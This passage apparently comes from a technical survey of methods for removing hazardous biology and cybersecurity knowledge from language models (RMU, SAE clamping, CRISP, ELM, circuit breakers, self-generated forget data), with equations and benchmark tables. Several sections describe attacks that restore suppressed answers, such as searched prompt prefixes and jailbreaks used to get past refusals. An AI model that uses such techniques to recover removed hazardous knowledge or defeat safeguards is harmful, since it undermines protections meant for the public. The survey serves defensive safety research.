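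Later work shows that failure with incomplete data is not inevitable. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, repaired poisoned classifiers with only 10% of the bad images identified. Their method, RELOAD, can also run after the developer has deleted the forget set. It uses gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Because the loss adds up over examples, the gradient for the deleted data follows by subtraction:

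$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D_f)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D_r)$$

In RELOAD, the developer saves the gradient for the full training data $D$ at the end of training and later computes the gradient for the retain set $D_r$. The method then takes one step that makes the model worse on the deleted data, resets the weights most closely tied to that data, and trains the model again on $D_r$. This would let a developer delete hazardous documents early. But someone still has to identify those documents to keep them out of $D_r$, and a defender who has only downloaded the model has no saved gradient.

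### Facts that the forget set never mentions

The WMDP results have two possible explanations. Removal may generalise across a domain because the model stores related facts together, so removing some also removes others. Or the method may disrupt the model's response to anything that resembles the topic, so that certain words trigger nonsense while the facts stay in its weights. Either way, the model would fail ordinary questions about facts absent from the forget set, so a low WMDP score can't distinguish the two explanations, but other kinds of questions could.

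| Question put to the model | If removal generalises | If the method disrupts the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Absent hazardous fact, in the subject's usual terms | Fails | Fails |
| Absent hazardous fact, in unfamiliar terms | Fails | May answer correctly |
| Harmless question that contains a term from the forget set | Answers correctly | May fail |
| Hazardous question with text added to counter the disruption | Fails | May answer correctly |

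Some of the clearest evidence for disruption comes from how models answer harmless questions. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that a single token from the forget set could make a model misbehave on an otherwise unrelated question. They conclude that current methods "hide rather than erase" knowledge. RMU's large losses in introductory virology, which shares much of its vocabulary with the forget set, fit this account.

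Attacks on the model's input also suggest that unlearning disrupts access to knowledge rather than removing it. Pal and colleagues used an automated search to find text that would bring back the forgotten answers when placed before the questions. This text raised the biology accuracy of the model unlearned with the full forget set from 30.5% to 52.3%, recovering about 64% of what the model had lost. For the model unlearned with 5% of the set, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 48.7%. A short piece of text is unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

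The evidence on unfamiliar terms is weaker. Rinberg and colleagues found a gap between WMDP questions and questions on neighbouring topics. Disruption would produce such a gap, since the neighbouring questions cover the subject in different words. But some of them may need little specialist knowledge. In the researchers' test, people given an easier selection of questions without the source facts still answered nearly half correctly.

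There is some evidence that unlearning generalises beyond the exact wording in the forget set. In the Harry Potter test, NPO stopped the model from reproducing the novels' exact sentences even when the forget set contained only rewrites. General damage could explain part of this, because the model also lost knowledge it was supposed to keep. Kim and colleagues' experiment on invented authors found that forgetting some facts about a person had almost no effect on facts about the same person that were left out of the forget set. Some methods don't rely on generalisation. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that edits individual facts, so the defender has to supply every fact to be removed.

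On balance, disruption explains RMU's results on Zephyr-7B better than generalisation does, though the question remains open for other methods and models. This partly helps a defender without dangerous data, because disruption would probably extend to a forbidden branch of the subject that shares its vocabulary with branches the defender can study, at least while the developer controls the model and users ask in ordinary terms. However, a branch with its own specialised vocabulary could remain almost untouched.

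## Features inside the model that stand for a hazard

RMU uses forget data to determine which activations to disrupt. But a model that can discuss a hazard must already represent it in its activations, so developers might find that representation without forget data. A concept-level feature is a direction or unit inside a model that responds to a topic and that developers can alter directly. If a topic's name were enough to find the right feature, developers could remove the topic without collecting any documents about it.

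### Directions and names

The list of activations for one token, $h$, is like an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is another list of the same length, $v$, scaled so that its arrow has a length of one. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a single number, $v\cdot h$, which measures how far the activations point along $v$. If this number is large whenever a text concerns viruses and close to zero otherwise, $v$ is a direction for viruses. A developer can then subtract the topic from the activations:

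$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same, so this should do less collateral damage than disrupting the activations as a whole.

The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the model's activations on texts about the topic and subtract the average on other texts. This requires example texts, but the topic's name might work instead. The term "penetration testing", which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission, identifies a concept without describing any techniques. But a name adds nothing to what the model has learned, so it can only identify a concept that the model already represents separately from related ones.

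### Steering towards a novice

Li and colleagues used names in the first version of their WMDP paper, with a method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). They took keywords from their threat models and gave the model two short prompts for each keyword, one describing it as a novice in the subject and one describing it as an expert. The difference between the resulting activations was meant to point from expertise towards ignorance:

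$$h_{\text{control}}=M_{\text{frozen}}(p_{\text{novice}})-M_{\text{frozen}}(p_{\text{expert}})$$

CUT then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in that direction, by a distance that depended on a number $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\big\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x_f)-\big(M_{\text{frozen}}(x_f)+c\,h_{\text{control}}\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

It worked well on the original, larger set of WMDP questions. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues argued that the novice direction was more precise than a generic one, and that a badly chosen direction might damage the model in unintended ways.

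They changed their minds after further tests showed that the gain came from the size of the activations and that random vectors of the same length worked just as well. The simpler method, which used random vectors, became RMU.

This may happen because later layers rescale activations to a standard size before using them. CUT adds the same vector to every token in a passage, which leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. But if the added vector is 100 times as long as the original activations, rescaling shrinks the original part to only about 1% of what those layers use. A random vector of that length has the same effect.

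CUT got its information about the hazard from keywords, which determined the direction, and from a forget set of biology papers and code, which determined the text the method should affect. A random vector contains no information about biology, so if one works as well as the keyword direction, the keywords contributed nothing that the tests could detect, and the information identifying the hazard came from the forget set.

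Concept vectors may still be useful despite this result. The novice direction may have represented ignorance, and a gentler method might have depended on that. But if steering a model along a concept vector lowers its score, a developer needs to try a random vector too before concluding that the first one represented the concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

CUT's designers chose its directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns thousands of directions at once, without labels for what they mean. Researchers use SAEs because models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so a single number in the activations usually responds to several unrelated concepts.

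An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a combination of features, then tries to rebuild the original from them:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector. The function $\sigma$ sets many of the entries in $a$ to zero and lets none of them be negative. Each column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ to minimise

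$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

The reconstruction term, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2$, is small when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The sparsity term, $\lVert a\rVert_1$, adds up the activity of all the features, which penalizes the SAE for each one it uses. Without this term, the SAE could spread every concept over thousands of features that meant nothing individually. But if $\lambda$ is too large, the SAE uses too few features and leaves out detail, which developers then can't edit because no feature represents it.

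One SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has about 16,000 features, of which about 59 are active on a typical token. Training an SAE requires only ordinary text. People work out what a feature represents after training, usually by having a language model read the passages that activate it most and write a short label. Neuronpedia, a public website, collects these labels.

### Setting features to zero, and below zero

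In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this approach on WMDP biology with two small Gemma models. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For gemma-2b-it, this left 172 of the 1,273 questions. Guessing still scores about 25% on this test. But the model starts at 100%, so the results are not comparable with ordinary WMDP scores.

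To change the model's behaviour, they clamped features, which means fixing their activity at a chosen value. If $S$ is the set of chosen features and $-c$ is the value, clamping changes the activations to

$$h'=h-\sum_{j\in S,\;a_j>0}(a_j+c)\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. With $c=0$, this removes the feature's contribution and nothing more, which is the SAE's version of subtracting a topic.

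In their main case study, Farrell and colleagues clamped one feature to different values while the model answered a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance. When they set the feature to zero, removing its contribution, the model still gave the correct answer more than 99% of the time. Its confidence began to fall only at values between −10 and −15. By about −20, it chose one particular wrong answer with more than 99% probability, and it failed on 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices. The model's scores on unrelated subjects did not change at these values.

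An SAE feature can't normally be negative, so setting one to a large negative value pushes the activations into a state that ordinary text would not produce. The model also behaved more like one that had learned something false than one that was ignorant, since an ignorant model should have spread its guesses over the four options.

Farrell and colleagues could lower the score on many questions at once by using 10 or more features. The stronger Gemma model then did about as badly on WMDP as it did after RMU, but its score on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell further. However, it predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the RMU models did. They concluded that SAEs or the ways of using them would need to improve a great deal.

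They also ran the test that had undermined CUT. They used the chosen biology features to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activations along the direction of a randomly selected feature. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage, so the directions mattered. In the older gemma-2b-it, some random directions worked just as well, so the features seem to have been useful there mainly for detecting biology.

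### Intervening only when the topic comes up

If features work well as detectors, a developer could use them to decide whether to intervene. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this on Gemma-2-2B. "Clamp Prime" raises the activity level a feature must reach before it is clamped, so faint traces of a topic are ignored. "Refusal clamp" uses the hazard features only as a trigger. When one is active enough, the method clamps a different feature, whose label links it to refusing requests.

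| Version | WMDP biology | Four unrelated MMLU subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance MMLU accuracy that the model keeps by the share of above-chance WMDP accuracy that it loses. Refusal clamp scores highest by a small margin, and only because the score weights the two goals equally. A developer who cared more about general ability would choose RMU.

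The name "refusal clamp" is also misleading. The best version set the refusal feature to −500, which should make refusals less likely if the label is right. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked this model with an automated search for harmful answers, it produced gibberish instead of refusing. This is consistent with the size of the change mattering more than the meaning of the feature, but they did not test a random feature for comparison.

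Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, look at the whole prompt before intervening. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, calculates the share of tokens on which at least one hazard feature is active:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } j\in S \text{ has } a_j(t)>0\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the prompt $x$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the method clamps all the hazard features on every token; otherwise it changes nothing. The researchers set the threshold so that about 95% of passages from Wikipedia fell below it. A single mention of a virus in a history question should therefore not trigger the clamping, whereas Farrell and colleagues' method would respond to it.

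On the WMDP biology questions that gemma-2-2b-it had reliably answered, the guardrail lowered accuracy from 100% to 29.6%. RMU lowered it to 50.0%, and Farrell and colleagues' method to 59.2%. The comparison included only settings that kept at least 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects (history, geography, computer science and human aging). This requirement probably ruled out the stronger versions of RMU, and it didn't test whether the guardrail also blocked ordinary biology.

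These methods don't change the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch them off. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to stop activating the hazard features. It selects features that are active more often and more strongly on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. Training then reduces the activation of those features on the hazardous text and keeps the model's activations on the harmless text close to the original. The table shows the biology results, with scores for high-school and college biology in the third column.

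| Model and method | WMDP biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
| ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% |
| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |

CRISP removed about as much hazardous knowledge as RMU and kept much more ordinary biology, which is the main benefit researchers hoped for from editing features. Its lead was smaller in cybersecurity. Ashuach and colleagues did not report virology separately, so the table doesn't show whether CRISP avoids RMU's largest loss. They tried 200 settings for each method, chose among them partly by their accuracy on half of the WMDP questions, and then tested on the other half.

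*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) also uses SAE features to guide weight changes, here to remove cybersecurity knowledge from gemma-2b-it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) advises against ranking such methods together with guardrails that act while the model runs, because the two are tested differently and fail in different ways. Ren and colleagues class SAE editing as suppression. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports an attack that restored nearly all the answers that clamping had suppressed.

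### Using the model's own judgement

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) identifies a concept without a separate tool such as an SAE. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the model itself as a classifier that judges whether a piece of text shows knowledge of the concept. They then train it to give less probability to text that does. In outline, the goal is a new distribution

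$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;P(x)\left(\frac{P(\text{novice}\mid x)}{P(\text{expert}\mid x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives to text $x$, the fraction is the probability that a novice wrote the text divided by the probability that an expert did, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is proportional to $P(x\mid\text{novice})/P(x\mid\text{expert})$. The model can supply both probabilities if it reads the text after an introduction that describes the writer as a novice or as an expert. With $\eta=1$, a continuation that is ten times as likely from an expert as from a novice becomes a tenth as probable as before, relative to a continuation that is equally likely from both.

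CUT also compared a novice with an expert, but it reduced the comparison to one vector per keyword, which a random vector could replace. ELM's comparison sets a separate target for every possible next word, so random numbers could not replace it. ELM stores its changes in small additions to the model's weights.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* reports that accuracy on questions about the removed subjects fell almost to chance. Gandikota and colleagues also found that their method, ELM, removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B and kept the model fluent. In the same comparison, Eldan and Russinovich's method left too much knowledge in place, and RMU had little effect at the settings tested. Gandikota and colleagues add that a wider search might have found better settings, and Zhu and colleagues later used RMU to remove most of this knowledge from other models.

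ELM did worse in Ashuach and colleagues' tests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.4% on WMDP biology after ELM and lost more ordinary biology knowledge than it did after RMU. Given the opening of a harmless sentence about how viruses replicate, an ELM model output text saying it would talk about something else.

A developer can describe the concept to ELM in a few words, but the method still needs passages of text on which to make its comparisons, and the choice of passages strongly affects the results. The two teams that tested ELM on Llama 3 with the experts' papers and a synthetic textbook each found a large difference between the two texts, though they disagreed about which worked better. This suggests that the model's internal representation of the concept is not enough on its own.

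### Where the examples come back

Nearly all of the experiments with features used hazardous examples, or at least the yellow-level documents that stand in for them, even though features were meant to let developers work without such examples.

| Method | How it identifies the target | Hazard-related material used |
|---|---|---|
| CUT | Prompts built from keywords | WMDP forget set |
| Fixed clamping | Features common in the forget set and rare on Wikipedia | WMDP forget set |
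| Conditional clamping | Features common in the forget set and rare in general biology | WMDP forget set |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | Features much more active on the forget set than on Wikipedia | WMDP forget set |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails with a label search | Features labelled as biology or cybersecurity | WMDP questions, to choose a threshold |
| CRISP | Features more active on the forget set than on harmless text in the field | WMDP forget set and half of the questions |
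| ELM | The model's comparison of a novice with an expert | Passages about the subject |

Of the methods in this group, the label search comes closest to removing a hazard by name. Muhamed and colleagues searched Neuronpedia for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and used the 20 most relevant features for each in their guardrail, with no forget set or retain set at this stage. They report that the guardrail still beat RMU and fixed clamping in both subjects, so a name can be enough to find features that lower a WMDP score.

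However, the features they searched for represent biology, not biological weapons. A guardrail that blocked every question about biology would do very well on this test, because the model would fail all the WMDP questions and its answers on history and geography would not change. The experiment therefore shows that searching by name can find the features for a subject, but it leaves open whether it can find the features for the dangerous part of that subject.

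The threshold was also difficult to set. Without a retain set, the researchers tried nine values and reported the best, which was 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. A defender without test questions would not have known that the two subjects needed such different thresholds. The number of features and the strength of the clamp also came from earlier experiments that did use the forget set. Other methods also need data to choose their settings. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* ran a separate evaluation for every candidate combination of layer and strength when it moved its method to Zephyr-7B.

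A search for a feature narrower than biology might find nothing, because training an SAE favors features for common topics. Suppose a feature for a topic lowers the training loss by $g$ on each token where the topic appears, and the topic makes up a share $p$ of the training text. The feature then lowers the average loss by $pg$. If general biology made up one token in 1,000 and a particular weapons procedure one in 10 million, the feature for the procedure would have to lower the loss 10,000 times as much per token to be equally useful. With a limited number of features, the SAE would probably represent the procedure as a mixture of broader ones or leave it out. A developer could correct this by training the SAE on text that contains more hazardous material, but would then have to hold that text.

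The feature in Farrell and colleagues' case study was broad, responding to evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation in general. It was up to four times as active on WMDP text as on web text, but a student's question about how finches evolved could presumably activate it too.

Labels can also be wrong. Ashuach and colleagues found that two of the features CRISP selected in Gemma-2-2B had labels about flowers and a financial crisis, but the first also responded to text about viral replication and the second to text about poisoning and terrorism. A developer who searched the labels for biological hazards would have missed both. CRISP found them only because it compared the features' activity on hazardous and harmless documents.

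This comparison also explains how CRISP kept so much ordinary biology. Comparing a forget set with Wikipedia mostly finds features that separate biology from everything else, while comparing it with general biology papers finds features that separate expert virology from the rest of biology, which is much closer to what a developer wants. But the second comparison requires both hazardous and harmless documents, so a defender who cannot hold hazardous material cannot make it.

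Features may still reduce how much material a defender needs. Muhamed and colleagues' guardrail kept WMDP accuracy below 40% with only 20% of the original forget and retain data. A guardrail only has to recognise that a prompt concerns the hazard, so a defender could check it with a list of questions, without the answers. Such a list could itself be sensitive, as the 122 questions withheld from WMDP were, but it should be less dangerous than documents that explain how to do what the questions ask about.

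The method also works only on models that have an SAE. Khoriaty and colleagues note that training one and labelling its features is slow and expensive, so most researchers rely on SAEs that others have published. The SAE experiments described here all used models with between two and eight billion weights, far smaller than the models whose knowledge of weapons causes the most concern.

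## Outputs drawn from the model itself

A model that can describe a hazard can also write the text developers need to remove its knowledge of that hazard. The textbook method relies on an outside model, which may contain more or less information about the subject than the target model. If the target model writes the forget set, the text at least comes from the same weights the developers want to change.

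Self-generated forget data is text that developers draw from the target model to survey what it knows about a subject. Red-team outputs are harmful text that testers or automated tools draw from a model while looking for failures in its safeguards. The same passage could appear in either collection, but the two tend to have different gaps. A good survey covers a subject evenly, including facts that the model states freely. A red team returns to the weaknesses it has found, so its collection may contain hundreds of examples of one failure and none from an area nobody tested. Developers also use red-team outputs to train classifiers that block harmful text.

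### Subtracting what a harmful copy has learned

One way to use harmful answers as forget data is to train a copy of the model to give them, then move the original model in the opposite direction. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, call their version Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU). If $\theta_o$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ for the weights of the harmful copy, the new weights are

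$$\theta_u=\theta_o-(\theta_{\text{bad}}-\theta_o)$$

The bracketed term represents what the copy learned, and subtracting it should make harmful answers less likely. On its own, this reduced the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that GPT-4 judged harmful only from 57% to 35%. SKU therefore trains the copy in two further ways. The copy learns to give harmful answers to the wrong questions, which exposes it to more varied content. It also learns to move away from the original model's answers to harmless questions, so that the subtraction pushes the final model back towards them.

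With these additions, the share fell to 3%, and to 3.5% on harmful questions that were not in the training data. Without the mismatched answers, it fell only to 28.5%. Gradient ascent lowered the share to 2%, but left the model writing nonsense in reply to ordinary questions. SKU kept those replies fluent, although they became much less similar to the original model's.

The harmful questions and answers came from a public dataset, so the experiment shows that such pairs can work as forget data, but it does not show that a model can supply them. Liu, Dou and colleagues also tested only direct questions, not jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Testing with jailbreaks would matter most to a developer who builds a forget set from successful ones.

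Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, keep the idea of subtraction but have the target model write the forget data. An automated search tries many instructions and scores the text that each one draws from the model. The score combines relevance, $\tau$, with diversity, $v$:

$$\text{score}=\left(\frac{\alpha}{v}+\frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and diversity. This kind of average is low if either part is low, so the search can't succeed by repeating one highly relevant sentence or by collecting varied text on other subjects. The diversity measure roughly counts the different texts. Ten identical texts would score 1, and ten with nothing in common would score 10.

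The method then trains a small add-on module on this text and subtracts it from the model. Because the subtraction also damages other abilities, the method trains a second module on retain data, adds it, and repeats the cycle with smaller corrections. After $t$ cycles the weights are

$$\Phi^{(t)}=\Phi_0-\mu_0\,\Delta\Phi^{(0)}_{\text{forget}}+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\lambda_i\,\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{\text{retain}}-\mu_i\,\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{\text{forget}}\right)$$

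where $\Phi_0$ is the original model, each $\Delta\Phi$ is a module, and $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_i$ set how strongly to apply it.

The table compares this method on Llama-3-8B with a single subtraction of a module trained on existing outside data. Lower scores mean more removal.

| Target | Original | Outside data | Self-generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score on hard prompts | 0.731 | 0.448 | 0.305 |
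| Recognising people's names in text (F1 score) | 0.537 | 0.248 | 0.143 |
| Share of coding tasks solved | 0.693 | 0.019 | 0.003 |

The two methods differ in both the data and the number of steps, so the table doesn't show how much the self-generated data contributed. Xie and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using one subtraction for each dataset and adjusting its strength until the toxicity scores were similar (0.325 with outside data and 0.342 with self-generated data). Self-generated data did less damage to general language ability. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went from 7.2 in the original model to 7.8 with self-generated data and 10.4 with outside data. Xie and colleagues don't explain why outside data gave a toxicity score of 0.325 here and 0.448 in the main results, with almost the same perplexity both times.

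For name recognition, the repeated repairs seem to have mattered more than the source of the data. The model's average score on the categories it was supposed to keep recognising (organisations, concepts, locations and dates) was 0.464 at the start. After a single subtraction that removed about the same amount of name recognition, it was 0.228 with outside data and 0.280 with self-generated data. The full method raised it to 0.493. For coding, using either dataset removed nearly all of the model's ability and lowered its GSM8K score from about 74% to 65%.

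None of these tasks involved weapons knowledge. Toxicity is a way of writing, and recognising names and writing code are skills, so the search did not have to find every item in a body of facts. The toxicity and coding experiments also used prompts from public datasets and an automatic way to score relevance, such as running the code to see whether it worked, and a defender might have neither. Xie and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that automatic scoring is available, because developers need a measure for evaluation anyway. That is reasonable for code, but a program that could tell correct weapons instructions from plausible nonsense would have to contain the knowledge the defender is trying not to hold.

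### Rerouting harmful answers

Attackers can phrase a harmful request in countless ways, but many of those requests lead to the same harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore train on answers. Their method, Representation Rerouting (RR), changes what happens inside the model when it begins to write harmful text, whatever the prompt. RR is one of the methods that Zhu and colleagues later combined with synthetic textbooks.

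The training data consists of harmful examples, $x_s$, and ordinary ones, $x_r$. Let $h_0$ be the original model's activations and $h$ those of the model in training. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Reducing $\mathcal{L}_s$ turns the activations on harmful text away from their old direction, and reducing $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps the activations on ordinary text the same. Training starts with all the weight on $\mathcal{L}_s$ and gradually shifts weight to $\mathcal{L}_r$ until the two are weighted equally. Zou and colleagues could not get RMU's loss to work in this setting, but noticed that rerouted activations often became much larger, as they do with RMU.

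If a model already refuses harmful requests, its activations may represent a refusal when a training example includes the request, and the method would then reroute the refusal instead of the harmful content. Zou and colleagues solved this by deleting the request from the harmful examples and keeping only the answer. A red team's record could therefore be useful for removal even without the prompts that got past the safeguards.

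They tested the models with direct requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, Mistral-7B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, and Llama-3-8B's from 38.1% to 3.8%. Scores for general ability fell by less than 1%. The tests covered only single exchanges, not longer conversations in which a user could approach the subject gradually. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon disputed the claims of robustness. RR also did more damage to general ability in Zhu and colleagues' tests with real cybersecurity data, where it nearly destroyed Mistral's mathematical ability.

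Protection also depended on what the harmful examples covered. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. A developer whose red team never tested chemistry should therefore not expect training on outputs about other subjects to protect against chemical weapons.

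### A survey of biology and cybersecurity

The experiments most relevant to weapons knowledge are in *From Domains to Instances*, which introduces a method called BiForget. The target model first lists important points about a subject and writes short passages and answers about each one. To draw out what ordinary questions miss, the method then uses jailbreaks to get past refusals and collects question-and-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign that it may have memorised them. Generation stops when new passages no longer make the collection more varied. GPT-5 wrote the prompt templates, but the target model wrote all the forget data.

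The next table compares the resulting forget sets with WMDP's expert data and the synthetic textbook. A smaller distance from the subject's name means more relevant text.

| Forget set | Distance from name | Diversity | Number of 128-token passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, experts | 44.4 | 0.137 | 24,453 |
| Biology, textbook | 29.7 | 0.153 | 20,505 |
| Biology, BiForget | 19.9 | 0.363 | 9,196 |
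| Cyber, experts | 9.0 | 0.169 | 1,000 |
| Cyber, textbook | 63.4 | 0.161 | 20,893 |
| Cyber, BiForget | 49.4 | 0.324 | 9,403 |

BiForget produced the most varied text in both subjects. In biology, it needed less than half as many passages as the experts' set, but in cybersecurity it needed more than nine times as many. The results of unlearning with Llama-3-8B were as follows.

| Method and forget set | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | GSM8K |
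|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 71.1% | 47.2% | 63.8% | 73.1% |
| RMU, experts | 28.4% | 26.3% | 59.1% | 72.6% |
| RMU, BiForget | 26.5% | 28.6% | 62.7% | 72.6% |
| ELM, experts | 32.2% | 27.1% | 61.6% | 70.1% |
| ELM, BiForget | 29.3% | 33.9% | 57.3% | 70.2% |
| OBLIVIATE, experts | 32.1% | 25.7% | 61.7% | 64.9% |
| OBLIVIATE, BiForget | 24.4% | 26.5% | 61.0% | 70.1% |

With all three methods, BiForget lowered the biology WMDP score further than the experts' papers did. This is a strong result because the test questions came from those papers. Compared with the experts' papers, BiForget preserved more of the model's other knowledge, as measured by MMLU, with RMU but less with ELM.

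In cybersecurity, unlearning with BiForget's data removed less knowledge than the experts' data did in every comparison. The gap was widest with ELM, where the model's score, corrected for guessing, fell from about 30% to 3% with the experts' data and to 12% with the model's own. The paper attributes the weaker results to the model's limited knowledge of cybersecurity, which makes its forget data less faithful to the subject.

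The paper also reports that an automated jailbreak recovered fewer answers from models unlearned with BiForget's data than from those unlearned with other data. A separate experiment on the Harry Potter novels tested whether an outsider could still tell that the novels had been in the training data, with a score between −5 and 5 counting as success. The full method scored −15.1, compared with −24.5 without the jailbreaks and the search for memorised answers. This suggests that the harder-to-reach text these steps produce is useful, although even the full method left clear traces of the novels.

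### Gaps and inventions

The main argument for self-generated data is that users can get from a model only what it is able to produce. If developers could draw out everything it knows about a hazard, the forget set would omit nothing relevant and include nothing unnecessary. The appendix to *From Domains to Instances* tries to put this on a mathematical footing. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the real data behind the knowledge, $q$ the distribution of the synthetic text, and $g$ the average direction in which each would change the weights. If similar texts produce similar changes, then

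$$\lVert g(q)-g(p_f)\rVert\le L\,W_1(q,p_f)$$

Here $W_1$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $L$ is a constant. The paper assumes that the target model's text is closer to the real data than an outside model's text is, because the target model trained on that data. It concludes that the target model's text must also give a better direction.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula limits how large the error can be, and a source with a smaller limit can still have a larger actual error. The assumption about distance is also the point in dispute. An experiment on Harry Potter gives it some support, since the target model's text was at a distance of 14.9 from the subject's name, compared with 18.0 and 19.7 for text from two outside models. But that target model had been trained on the novels, and distance from the name is a poor guide to how well a forget set works.

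Direct measurements show that models' outputs omit much of their knowledge. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) prompts models to write facts about a person as triplets, such as "Harry Potter", "studied at" and "Hogwarts". The original model checks each triplet, and the method trains the model to assign a lower probability to the last part given the name. It also trains against longer descriptions that the original model wrote. The model writes new triplets in every round, so later rounds can catch facts that survived earlier ones.

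For 30 real people, the triplet method reduced the models' accuracy from 100% to zero on facts they had originally gotten right. Gradient ascent on the people's Wikipedia articles also reduced it to zero, but with a much larger loss of accuracy on other facts. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the tested facts about other people was 84.0% after the triplet method and 12.4% after gradient ascent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 70.3% and 20.6%. The zeros are less informative because Yamashita and colleagues checked the test scores every five rounds and used the first result where accuracy had reached zero. A defender without test questions could not do this.

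The triplets captured only 38.0% of the relevant facts that Mistral knew and 42.6% of those that Llama knew. The models still lost the rest, perhaps because the longer descriptions contained some of them or because the damage spread. When the researchers supplied a list of the kinds of facts to ask about, coverage rose to about 88% in both models. This made the removal more precise, and Llama kept 85.7% of its facts about other people instead of 70.3%. The kinds of facts that describe a person, such as birthplace and occupation, are easy to list, but a similar list for a weapon would require someone who knows what matters, and might itself be too sensitive to share.

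Many of the triplets were also wrong. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of Mistral's and 54.9% of Llama's to be correct. Checking them with a stronger model raised both figures to about 96%. With the checked triplets, Llama kept more unrelated knowledge but Mistral kept slightly less, so false statements don't always make removal worse.

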